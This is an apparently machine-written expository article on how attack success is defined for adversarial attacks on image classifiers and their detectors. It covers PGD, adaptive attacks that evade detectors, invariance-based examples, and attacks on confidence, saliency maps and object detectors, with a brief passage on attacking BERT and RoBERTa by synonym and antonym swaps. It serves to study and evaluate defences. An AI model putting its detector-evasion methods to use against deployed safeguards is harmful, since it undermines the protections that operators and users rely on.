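# What Counts as a Successful Adversarial Attack on a Classifier or Its Detector

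## Classifiers, detectors and attack success rates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "ship" for a photograph, or "harmless" or "malicious" for a file. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate, usually small change to an input, intended to produce a wrong answer. One defence is to pair the classifier with a detector, which scores inputs and rejects those that look attacked. Researchers working on attacks and defences report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeded. They define success differently, so the same defence can look strong or useless depending on the definition.

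An attacker slightly alters the pixels of a dog photograph and submits it to a system that has both a classifier and a detector. The detector raises no alarm, and the classifier outputs "dog", as it did for the original. The attacker got an altered picture past the component meant to catch altered pictures, but the system still gave the right answer, and it is hard to say what harm resulted. Depending on the definition, the picture counts as a success, counts as a failure, or is excluded from the count.

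### Labels, budgets and attacks

The predicted label is the class the classifier outputs for an input. The true label is the class the input belongs to, according to human judgment or a stated ground truth. In the example, both labels are "dog" throughout. The usual attack makes the two labels differ. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an evasion attack in its taxonomy as one that alters an input to a deployed model so that the model's answer changes, while "humans still recognize it as part of the original class".

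Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an input so that its true label stays the same. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is stated in a particular measure of distance. A common budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Another common measure is L2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

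L∞ and L2 budgets do not convert neatly. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a new detector at 8/255 in L∞ and also at 3.0 in L2. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget allows every change that the L∞ budget allows and many more.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines both cases. Let C(x) be the predicted label of x, and let x′ be an altered input close to x. Then x′ is an untargeted adversarial example if C(x′) ≠ C(x), and a targeted one if C(x′) = t, where t is a different class that the attacker chose beforehand. Getting the dog picture labeled as anything other than a dog is an untargeted attack, while aiming for "ship" is a targeted one,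 which is harder because only one wrong answer will do. Both definitions require a changed prediction, so the dog picture is not an adversarial example under either, though other definitions would include some inputs whose predicted label doesn't change.

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a general test of robustness. It starts from a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise it. The attacker moves each value one step of size α in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

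x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which pulls the input back to within ε of the original. A targeted attack runs the same procedure but lowers the loss on the target class. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, four steps in the same direction change a pixel value by the maximum allowed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take seven such steps to make training examples for their detector and 80 to test it. Even 80 may be a small number, because a strong attack can need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

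Basic PGD raises a loss without checking whether the label has changed, so a run can lower the classifier's confidence in "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55 and leave the predicted label unchanged. The dog picture could be the result of such a run, where an attack on the classifier ran out of budget. It could equally come from someone who only wanted to get past the detector, and the file alone is not enough to tell which.

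### Detectors and thresholds

A detector computes a score g(x) for each input, with higher values for inputs more likely to have been attacked, and rejects the input when the score exceeds a threshold φ. Detectors compute this score in different ways. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network and give an input a higher score when this network assigns less probability to the classifier's predicted label. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) counts how many of a chosen set of internal features an image activates in a vision-language model, which takes both images and text.

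The choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it rejects. Defenders seldom know what attacks will come, so they usually set the threshold using clean inputs alone. The sparse-autoencoder detector, for instance, uses the score that only 2% of 100 held-out clean images exceed. Its threshold therefore depends on the two or three highest scores, and the false positive rate on new images could easily differ from 2%. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%, so they need a larger set and calibrate on 50,000 clean images.

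To see the trade-off, suppose five clean images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, and five attacked images score 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. With φ = 0.25, the detector catches all five attacks but rejects one clean image, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising φ to 0.65 removes the false positive but misses two attacks, so detection falls to 60%. The clean image at 0.60 scores higher than those two attacks, and as Wan and Yang point out, no single threshold can accept a clean image while rejecting an attack with a lower score.

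The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing, as *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) explains. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the toy case, the attacked input scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92.

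A detector with a respectable AUC can still perform poorly in practice, because the AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an AUC of about 0.79 on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks aimed at both the classifier and their detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 21.5% of the attacks. A detection rate is also misleading without its false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner retested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that detecting 70% of attacks required rejecting 40% of clean images.

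### Attackers who know about the detector

Nothing so far specifies what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers. The first is unaware of the detector and tries only to fool the classifier. The second knows the detector's parameters and tries to fool both. The third falls between them, knowing how the defender trained the detector but having no access to the trained detector itself. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defence is completely specified, and that if the defender then changes the defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the change.

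An attack's measured success can depend heavily on whether it takes the detector into account. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) examined a defence that plants "honeypots" in a classifier, which are patterns that attacks tend to drift towards and that a detector can then recognise. The defence's designers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers. A simple one-step attack that ignored the detector cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.994. Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and all their targeted attacks succeeded with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate.

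Other detectors show the same weakness. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple ones, each through its own score. These scores were based on signals such as the classifier's confidence or the distance of an image's internal features from those of clean images. Between 97% and 100% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10 the AUCs fell to about 0.03 or lower, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, because the attacker had pushed the scores of attacked images below those of almost all clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, trained on attacks of this kind, let through 57%.

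The 57% figure is for the 8/255 budget. Under the L2 budget of 3.0, the figure on CIFAR-10 was 96%. On STL-10, whose images are natively 96 pixels square, the order reversed, with 51% getting past at 8/255 and 38% at the L2 budget. Image size may explain part of this, since at that resolution the full 8/255 comes to an L2 distance of about 5.2, making 3.0 the smaller budget, unlike on CIFAR-10. The L2 attack also used a different search method, one absent from the detector's training, so the budget is unlikely to be the full explanation.

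Wan and Yang report that VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 clean images. Their attacker optimised only for misclassification, and the detector scored the images afterwards. The result is strong for attackers who do not know about the detector, but it does not cover attackers who do. Carlini and Wagner regard the unaware attacker as the minimum that any detector should handle, and NIST calls for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks.

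### What the attack success rate leaves open

For n attacked inputs x′₁, …, x′ₙ made from originals x₁, …, xₙ, the plain attack success rate is

ASR = (1/n) · Σ S(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

where S is 1 if the attack on that input succeeded and 0 if it did not. For an untargeted attack, S is usually 1 when C(x′ᵢ) differs from the true label yᵢ; for a targeted attack, when C(x′ᵢ) equals the target. The arithmetic is trivial. The formula leaves open the success condition, the choice of inputs to count, and the detector's operating point, meaning the threshold at which it runs.

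Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 photographs. The classifier labelled 80 of the originals correctly. After the attack it labels 20 correctly, all from among those 80, so 60 labels are newly wrong. At a threshold with 5% false positives the detector rejects 60 of the 100 attacked photographs, including 45 of the 60 with newly wrong labels. At a stricter limit of 1% false positives it rejects only 30 of those 60. The same hundred files then support all of these rates:

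| Success condition | Inputs counted | False positive rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong after the attack | All 100 | No detector | 80% |
| Label wrong after the attack | 80 correct at first | No detector | 75% |
| Not rejected, whatever the label | All 100 | 5% | 40% |
| Label wrong and not rejected | 80 correct at first | 5% | 19% |
| Label wrong and not rejected | 80 correct at first | 1% | 38% |

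If the photograph of the dog is one of the 20 that the classifier still labels correctly, it counts as a success in the third row and as a failure in the other rows that include it.

Published definitions differ along the same lines. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) counts an attack as failed if the detector rejects the input, and otherwise judges it by the label. Its measure is therefore a joint success rate, the share of inputs that are both misclassified and not rejected. A detector's AUC does not measure whether the classifier misclassified the attacked images. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses AUC as its main measure for a detector, so it also reports the classifier's accuracy under attack to verify that the attacks worked.

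The choice of inputs affects the attack success rate even when there is no detector. Fenaux and Kerschbaum warn that the usual rate "rewards attacking already poorly performing models". They compare several classifiers, including a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that mislabels 24% of clean images from the ImageNet collection. An attacker who changed nothing would score 24% against it. Counting only images that the classifier first got right avoids this problem. Many detector studies go further and keep only the attacks that fooled the classifier. Wan and Yang started from 5,000 images and computed their PGD detection rate on the 3,066 whose label went from right to wrong, so their 99.97% rate means the detector missed one image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far likewise keep only successful targeted attacks. Both studies would have excluded the dog picture before computing a rate.

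Changing a detector's operating point can affect a result as much as changing the attack. On the same attacked CIFAR-10 images, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector missed about 78% of successful PGD attacks at a 1% false positive rate and about 61% at 5%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They discuss attacks on generative AI, but their argument also applies to classifiers and detectors. Two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities. For defences that reject inputs, the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes reporting the whole ROC curve, which at least lets readers find the detection rate at a false positive rate the application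 could tolerate.

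## Whether an input that leaves the prediction unchanged can be adversarial

A short argument says that the altered dog photograph is no successful attack on the classifier:

1. An attack must cause an error.
2. An error is an output that is wrong for the input.
3. The same correct output on the same content is not wrong.

Much of the literature roughly requires an adversarial input to change the model's prediction. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (2024), which attacks models that predict the outcomes of business processes, counts an attack as successful when the prediction changes and requires the true class to stay the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest accepted definition as an input that an attacker designs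 "to fool the model into producing an incorrect output". An altered image of a dog that the model still correctly labels "dog" doesn't meet this definition either.

The argument holds for the dog photograph, but it depends on some assumptions. The content must stay the same, because if the alteration turns the dog into a cat, the unchanged answer "dog" is now wrong. The classifier must also have been right about the original. If it labeled the original a cat and still does, the output is wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. Finally, the label must be the whole output, whereas many systems also report a confidence, an explanation or a position, any of which can go wrong while the label stays right. An attack may not even require an error, since an attacker who slows a system until it is useless has done damage without producing a wrong answer.

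### Three definitions of success

Definitions of a successful attack differ in what they compare the new prediction with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted those then in use into three. Let C(x) be the predicted label of x, as before, and let O(x) be its true label. (The O is for "oracle", the usual word in this literature for whoever supplies true labels.) An altered input x′ close to x is a success under

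- **prediction change** if C(x′) ≠ C(x),
- **corrupted instance** if C(x′) ≠ O(x),
- **error region** if C(x′) ≠ O(x′).

The prediction-change definition doesn't use true labels. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, so the correct label is that of x. The error-region definition requires the classifier to be wrong about x′ itself, which is the sense of error used in the argument above. Carlini and Wagner define an untargeted adversarial example by prediction change, while the usual attack success rate follows the corrupted-instance definition because it compares the new prediction with the true label of x.

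The definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original correctly and no change within the budget alters the true label. Without the second condition, they can disagree. The table starts from a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels "dog".

| True label | Predicted label | Example | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Still a dog, output "dog" | No | No | No |
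| Kept | Changed | Still a dog, output "ship" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed | Kept | Now a cat, output "dog" | No | No | Yes |
| Changed | Changed | Now a cat, output "cat" or "ship" | Yes | Yes | Only for "ship" |

If an altered image of a dog still shows a dog and the classifier still labels it "dog", the attack fails under every definition. If the altered image now shows a cat but the classifier still labels it "dog", the attack succeeds only under the error region definition, and an evaluation that uses either of the other definitions will record that the classifier resisted the attack. When both the true label and the prediction change, the classifier may have correctly identified what the altered image shows.

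Suppose the classifier already mistook the original dog for a cat, and the attacker submits the file unchanged. The prediction-change definition does not count this as a success, but the other two do, because "cat" is wrong for this picture. Diochnos and colleagues show that with a budget of zero, the prediction-change risk is zero and the other two risks equal the classifier's ordinary error rate. The prediction-change definition also counts it as a success when an alteration moves the label from "cat" to the correct "dog", even though this corrects a mistake. A stricter definition requires the new prediction to be wrong for both the original and the altered input, and subtracts the errors that existed before the attack.

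The definitions can assign very different risks to the same classifier, which is easiest to see where the truth is known exactly. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of random yes/no features, with classes fixed by rules of the form "all of these features are present". If a rule lists three features and a classifier has learned it perfectly, flipping one feature can change the prediction for half of all inputs: the one in eight with all three features present and the three in eight with exactly one missing. The risk at a budget of one flip is therefore 50% under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition it is zero, as it should be for a classifier that is never wrong.

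The opposite failure, where the true answer changes but the prediction doesn't, matters more here. Suppose the true rule requires five features, and the classifier requires those five and 95 others. It outputs "no" for almost every input and is right about 97% of the time, since only one input in 32 has all five features. An attacker must flip 50 features on average to change the prediction, but only about 2.5 to make it wrong, the average number missing among the five. Once all five are present, the true answer is "yes" and the classifier still outputs "no". The classifier is therefore very robust if an attack must change the prediction, but fragile if it only has to cause an error, entirely because of errors in which the prediction stays the same. FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces such over-long rules for a large set of targets.

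Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default and accept the other two as ways of approximating it. The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires O(x′), the true label of the altered input. The dataset includes the true label of the original, but someone has to label every altered input.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An input whose true label changes while the predicted label does not is an invariance-based adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term. Let G be the classifier's final decision, its vector of class scores, or the output of some layer inside it. Then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example of x if

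G(x*) = G(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x).

If G is an inner layer, everything computed after that layer is the same for both inputs, so the predicted label is the same too.

They contrast this with ordinary adversarial examples and then show that, with no limit on the size of the change, the same input can be both. Take an image that people read as a 5 and the classifier labels "3". If the attacker started from a correctly classified 5, it is an ordinary adversarial example, because the prediction changed while the digit stayed the same. If the attacker started from a correctly classified 3, it is an invariance-based one. The image and the error are the same in both cases. Whether the prediction changed depends on which image the attacker started from, and someone who has only the final image cannot determine that.

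Jacobsen and colleagues found such images by building an invertible network, one whose input can be computed back exactly from its output. The output consists of the class scores, which decide the label, and a remainder that doesn't affect it. They combined the class scores from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this result, since the network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard model. A gradient-based version of the attack on ResNet-152, which is not invertible, produced the same failure. They argue that this happens because standard training rewards a network for finding some features that predict the class, but not for using all of them.

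Tramèr and colleagues point out that, when applied to a classifier's final decisions, the definition is too easy to satisfy if the attacker may change anything. Given an image of an 8, the attacker could submit any unaltered digit of another class that the classifier mislabels as 8. They therefore add a budget, ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, and require that x* still belong to some class, which excludes an 8 blurred until it no longer shows a digit.

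### The human labelling study

The experiments use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. For each test digit, the attack takes the training digits of other classes, applies small rotations, shifts and similar changes that preserve their class, and picks the result nearest to the test digit. One version limits the L0 distance, which is the number of pixels changed. It groups the differences between the two images into clusters and copies only the clusters that matter to the digit's class, so changing a single stroke may turn an 8 into a 3. Successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. The L∞ version moves every pixel towards the other digit by at most ε, with ε = 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor under the same limits.

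The study's attack success rate measures how often alterations change the label people give a digit, and no classifier is involved. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and the researchers recorded a success when at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0% |
| L0 | 55% |
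| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The L0 figure is uncertain because the paper's breakdown of those 100 images adds up to 107: 55 relabelled, 34 with the original label and 18 without consensus. An earlier version of the study gives 48 in its text and 55% in its table. Either way, about half the images changed class, and the difference doesn't affect what follows.

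Tramèr and colleagues then ran classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the new human label on 33% of them. Neither a network trained to resist PGD at that budget nor Binary-ABS, another defence, matched it on any. These percentages come from about twenty images, so the exact values mean little, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one at both ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4, and on the L0 examples.

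The most telling result comes from a defence whose designers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move the prediction away from the correct label. The network output the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic examples at that budget, so the attack succeeded on 4% of them under the corrupted-instance definition. Measured against the labels that people gave the altered images, the network was wrong on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade set. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction does not change, and an unchanged prediction is wrong for the many images that people labelled as a different digit after the alteration.

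### Why ordinary robustness makes this worse

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that outputs the same label for every input. No attack can change its prediction, so it is perfectly robust by that test, but any attack that changes the input's true class succeeds because the label stays the same. A less extreme example is an MNIST classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. It resists most small changes in brightness, but a faint 1 and a faint 4 can become the same image after rounding.

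Their two-sphere example shows each failure separately. Points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. It measures the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and shift some of its length into the ten unused coordinates, which keeps it on the outer sphere but flips the prediction to "inner". The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length in those coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, while the prediction stays "inner". Neither method works from the other sphere. An evaluation that searches only for changed predictions would find nothing wrong with this classifier on the inner sphere.

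The general reason is how researchers measure the size of a change. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the smallest change to x that moves it into another true class. A good measure of distance would place every image of the same class nearer to x than any image of another class, but pixel distances do not. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels leaves it the same digit, yet by pixel distance it is a larger change than adding a short stroke that turns it into another. If a defender trains a classifier to be robust to changes up to a size ε that is below ε*(x), a larger but harmless change may still fool it. If ε is above ε*(x), the classifier has learned to ignore a change that alters the true class. No choice of ε avoids both problems. A distance that avoided them would be at least as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any image by its nearest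 labelled neighbour.

The experiments fit this account. As the training budget increased from 0 to 0.4, ordinary robustness rose and accuracy on the invariance-based examples fell. Networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were already more vulnerable to these examples than an undefended network, and a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one even on examples at 0.3 and above. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

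MNIST is unusual in that its perturbation budgets are much larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) common on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. They cite work showing that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead human labellers on CIFAR-10, and that on ImageNet, changes of 16/255 are enough to make a cat look like a shower curtain. A budget of 8/255 is well below both, so it is much safer to assume that the true label is unchanged at that size than at 0.4 on MNIST.

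The tradeoff also appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) attacked language models in two ways. One attack swapped words for synonyms, which should leave the right answer unchanged. The other swapped one word for its antonym, which should change the right answer. In one example, a model judged whether two questions were duplicates. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", the model still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

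On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training the model BERT to withstand synonym substitutions cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. Chen and colleagues then trained models to represent synonym versions similarly to the original and antonym versions differently. This lowered BERT's antonym rate to about 35%, with synonym attacks succeeding about 26% of the time. Some of the successful antonym attacks are probably spurious, because an opposite word does not always change the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, replacing "great" with "bad" in a remark about the weather leaves the inference intact, since it depends on the other half of the sentence.

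### Invariance since 2023

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train MNIST networks against both failures at once. They found that ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on the handmade invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example together gave 71.0% on the invariance examples and 79.0% against PGD, compared with 88.9% against PGD for a network trained against PGD alone. Training on one kind after the other worked less well. When an undefended network was trained on examples labelled by the algorithm that generated them, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten human volunteers, it fell only to 95.0%. A defence of this kind therefore needs people to label its training examples, which would be expensive on anything larger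 than MNIST.

Natural images no longer need an invertible network or an image editor. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, describe a method that walks from a source image, say a goose, towards a target image, say a Scottish terrier, without the classifier's confidence in "goose" dropping. At each step it takes the difference Δx between the target and the current image and removes the part that lies along the gradient g of the loss:

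Δx⊥ = η ( Δx − g · (g·Δx)/‖g‖² )

where η sets the step size. What remains runs at right angles to the direction in which the confidence changes fastest, so a small step leaves the confidence almost constant. The method adds a slight push to raise the confidence again, and stops if it has fallen too far. PGD follows the gradient, and this procedure avoids it.

On a normally trained ResNet-50, the final images were nearly indistinguishable from their targets, with the largest pixel difference averaging 0.046, or about 12/255. Confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from source to final image. Jacobsen and colleagues' point about the starting image applies here. The final picture is very different from the original goose image, but the model still predicts "goose". If the terrier photograph is treated as the starting image instead, the same picture is a standard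 targeted attack, in which a small change turns "Scottish terrier" into "goose" with a slightly larger perturbation budget than usual.

Adversarial training less clearly worsens the problem on natural images than on MNIST. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured average confidence in the source class across the triangle of images formed by blending a source image with two final images. For ResNet-50, this average rose from 0.56 with normal training to 0.83 with adversarial training, which supports the tradeoff. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, it fell from 0.68 to 0.59, though the adversarially trained version was also less confident about the source images themselves.

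*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Feather and colleagues (2023), who generated images that reproduce a network's internal activations for a natural image. When they matched the deeper layers, the images looked like noise and people named the object at close to chance. Adversarial training improved recognition more than any other remedy they tried. They tested inner layers with no limit on the perturbation, rather than final decisions within a limit as Tramèr and colleagues did, so their result does not contradict the tradeoff as it seems to. Noise also belongs to no class, so it would not be an invariance-based adversarial example under the bounded definition.

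A model can give the same answer after the content changes even when no one is attacking it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about an ordinary animal, all of them were right every time. After the researchers added a fifth leg, average accuracy fell to 25.11%. Guessing would give 50% on a yes/no question, so the models were mostly repeating the answer that fits the familiar animal. The extra leg is easy to see, and no one optimised the edit against a model. The unchanged answers are still errors under the error-region definition, but the models would appear stable in a test that counted changed answers.

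*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses two measures to test models that score how well a caption fits an image. The first is the average change in score when the caption is paraphrased. The second is the share of cases in which the true caption outscores one with the wrong object, colour or count. A model that gave every caption the same score would be perfect on the first measure and get zero on the second, much like the classifier that always outputs the same label.

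### Attacks on confidence and explanations

In all these cases, the label was wrong for the altered input. The attacks that follow keep the label correct, and some of them fail if the label changes.

Many systems act on a prediction only if the confidence is high enough. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on that confidence that succeeds only if the predicted label stays the same. The algorithm moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the confidence if the classifier is right, or in the opposite direction if it is wrong. If the label changes, the algorithm tries a smaller step, and if no step works, it returns the original image.

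Their example is a company that lends only when its model predicts with high confidence that an applicant will repay. Suppose the model predicts repayment for four applicants with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and is wrong only about the last. With a threshold of 0.80, the company makes three loans and all are repaid. An attacker then shifts the confidences to 0.75, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.88, so the company makes two loans and one of them defaults. The model still predicts repayment for all four applicants, so its accuracy stays at 75% and monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

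Attacks that leave the prediction unchanged need smaller changes to the input than ordinary attacks, because the input never has to cross the boundary between classes. Success is also a matter of degree, since making the classifier more confident in one wrong prediction than in one right one already does some harm. Under the strongest attack Galil and El-Yaniv tried on EfficientNet, an image classifier, about 20% of its most confident ImageNet predictions were wrong. The attacker must know which predictions are right, which limits the attack's use on a large scale.

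Explanations are a target as well. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most for the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, state their attack as an optimisation problem. With I(x) for the explanation of x and D for a measure of how much two explanations differ, the attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises D( I(x), I(x + δ) )
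subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) = C(x).

The attacks must leave the prediction unchanged as well as stay within the perturbation budget. Each attack takes up to 300 gradient steps and, from the images that keep the original label, selects the one whose explanation changed most. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the centre of the importance map as far as possible, and a third concentrates importance in a region that the attacker picks. In tests on 512 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the maps shifted to parts of the picture that a person would not consider relevant.

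Changing an explanation could cause medical harm even when the prediction stays the same. For example, a classifier might correctly label a tissue image "malignant" while an attacker changes the explanation map that the doctor uses to decide where to take a biopsy. Unlike a label, an explanation has no agreed true value to check against, so the attack's success is measured by how much the new explanation differs from the old one. This applies the prediction-change definition to a different output, and it has the same weakness, because a large change could be an improvement if the original map was misleading.

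A classifier that resists ordinary attacks may still have unstable explanations. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable under slight input noise, but it could make them less stable relative to the model's output. Adversarial training aims to keep the prediction constant within the perturbation budget, but it does not directly constrain the gradients used to compute the maps.

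### Object detectors, running cost and false alarms

An object detector, unlike the detectors in the previous section, finds the objects in a picture and returns a box, a class and a confidence for each. An attack on it can therefore succeed in more ways than an attack on a classifier. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by outcome. An attack may make the detector misclassify an object, miss it, or report objects that are not in the picture. ShiftAttack only moves the boxes, so the detector gives each object the correct class but the wrong location. For a robot arm or a car, this can matter as much as a wrong class.

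Because of this variety, a single success rate is of little use for evaluating an object detector. Winter and colleagues measure position errors and class errors separately. They also found that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims protected object detectors better than training on any single attack, which suggests that success takes more than one form.

Some attacks aim to increase the computation a system needs. Object detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes, then compare them with one another to delete the duplicates. PhantomSponges is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image to make the detector propose large numbers of non-existent objects, which overload the deletion step and slow the system down. It is designed to preserve detection of the real objects, so someone who checked only whether the real pedestrians and cars kept their correct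 labels would conclude that the attack had failed.

The phantom objects are also deliberate false alarms. An attacker could do the same to a detector that screens inputs for a classifier, by altering a harmless photograph until its score passes the threshold. The classifier would still label the photograph "dog", but the system would reject it, and a legitimate user would lose the service. If this happens often enough, the operator may raise the threshold to stop the complaints. In the earlier example with ten scores, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.65 let two real attacks through, so provoking false alarms can be the first stage of a different attack.

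The standard measures handle this case badly because the false positive rate covers only clean inputs. A photograph altered to provoke a rejection, but not to change the classifier's prediction, instead counts toward the detection rate as a correctly rejected attack. An attacker who floods the system with such photographs therefore improves the detector's measured performance. Yet these rejections are errors if the detector is meant to stop only images that would make the classifier fail, rather than all altered images.

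## Changed predictions that are not successful attacks

If an alteration turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat and the classifier outputs "cat", the classifier is right, but a success rate based only on changed labels counts the picture as a successful attack. The same problem occurs with other inputs, since a reworded film review may now express the opposite opinion, and an altered computer virus may no longer run.

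A valid attack keeps what it must keep. Let V(x, x′) be 1 if the altered input does so and 0 if it does not. The valid success rate is

(1/n) · Σ S(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) · V(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

which can never exceed the plain rate. For images, V usually requires the true label to stay the same. This is slightly stricter than the error-region definition, which also counts wrong answers on images whose true label has changed.

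### Attacked images that people also misread

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence designed to produce such cases. A second network redraws each input from the classifier's internal description of the class it predicted. If an attack has made the classifier label a 0 as an 8, the redrawn digit should look unlike the input, and three detectors check for mismatches of this kind. To get past them, an attacker may have to make the image really look like an 8. The paper calls such an attack "deflected".

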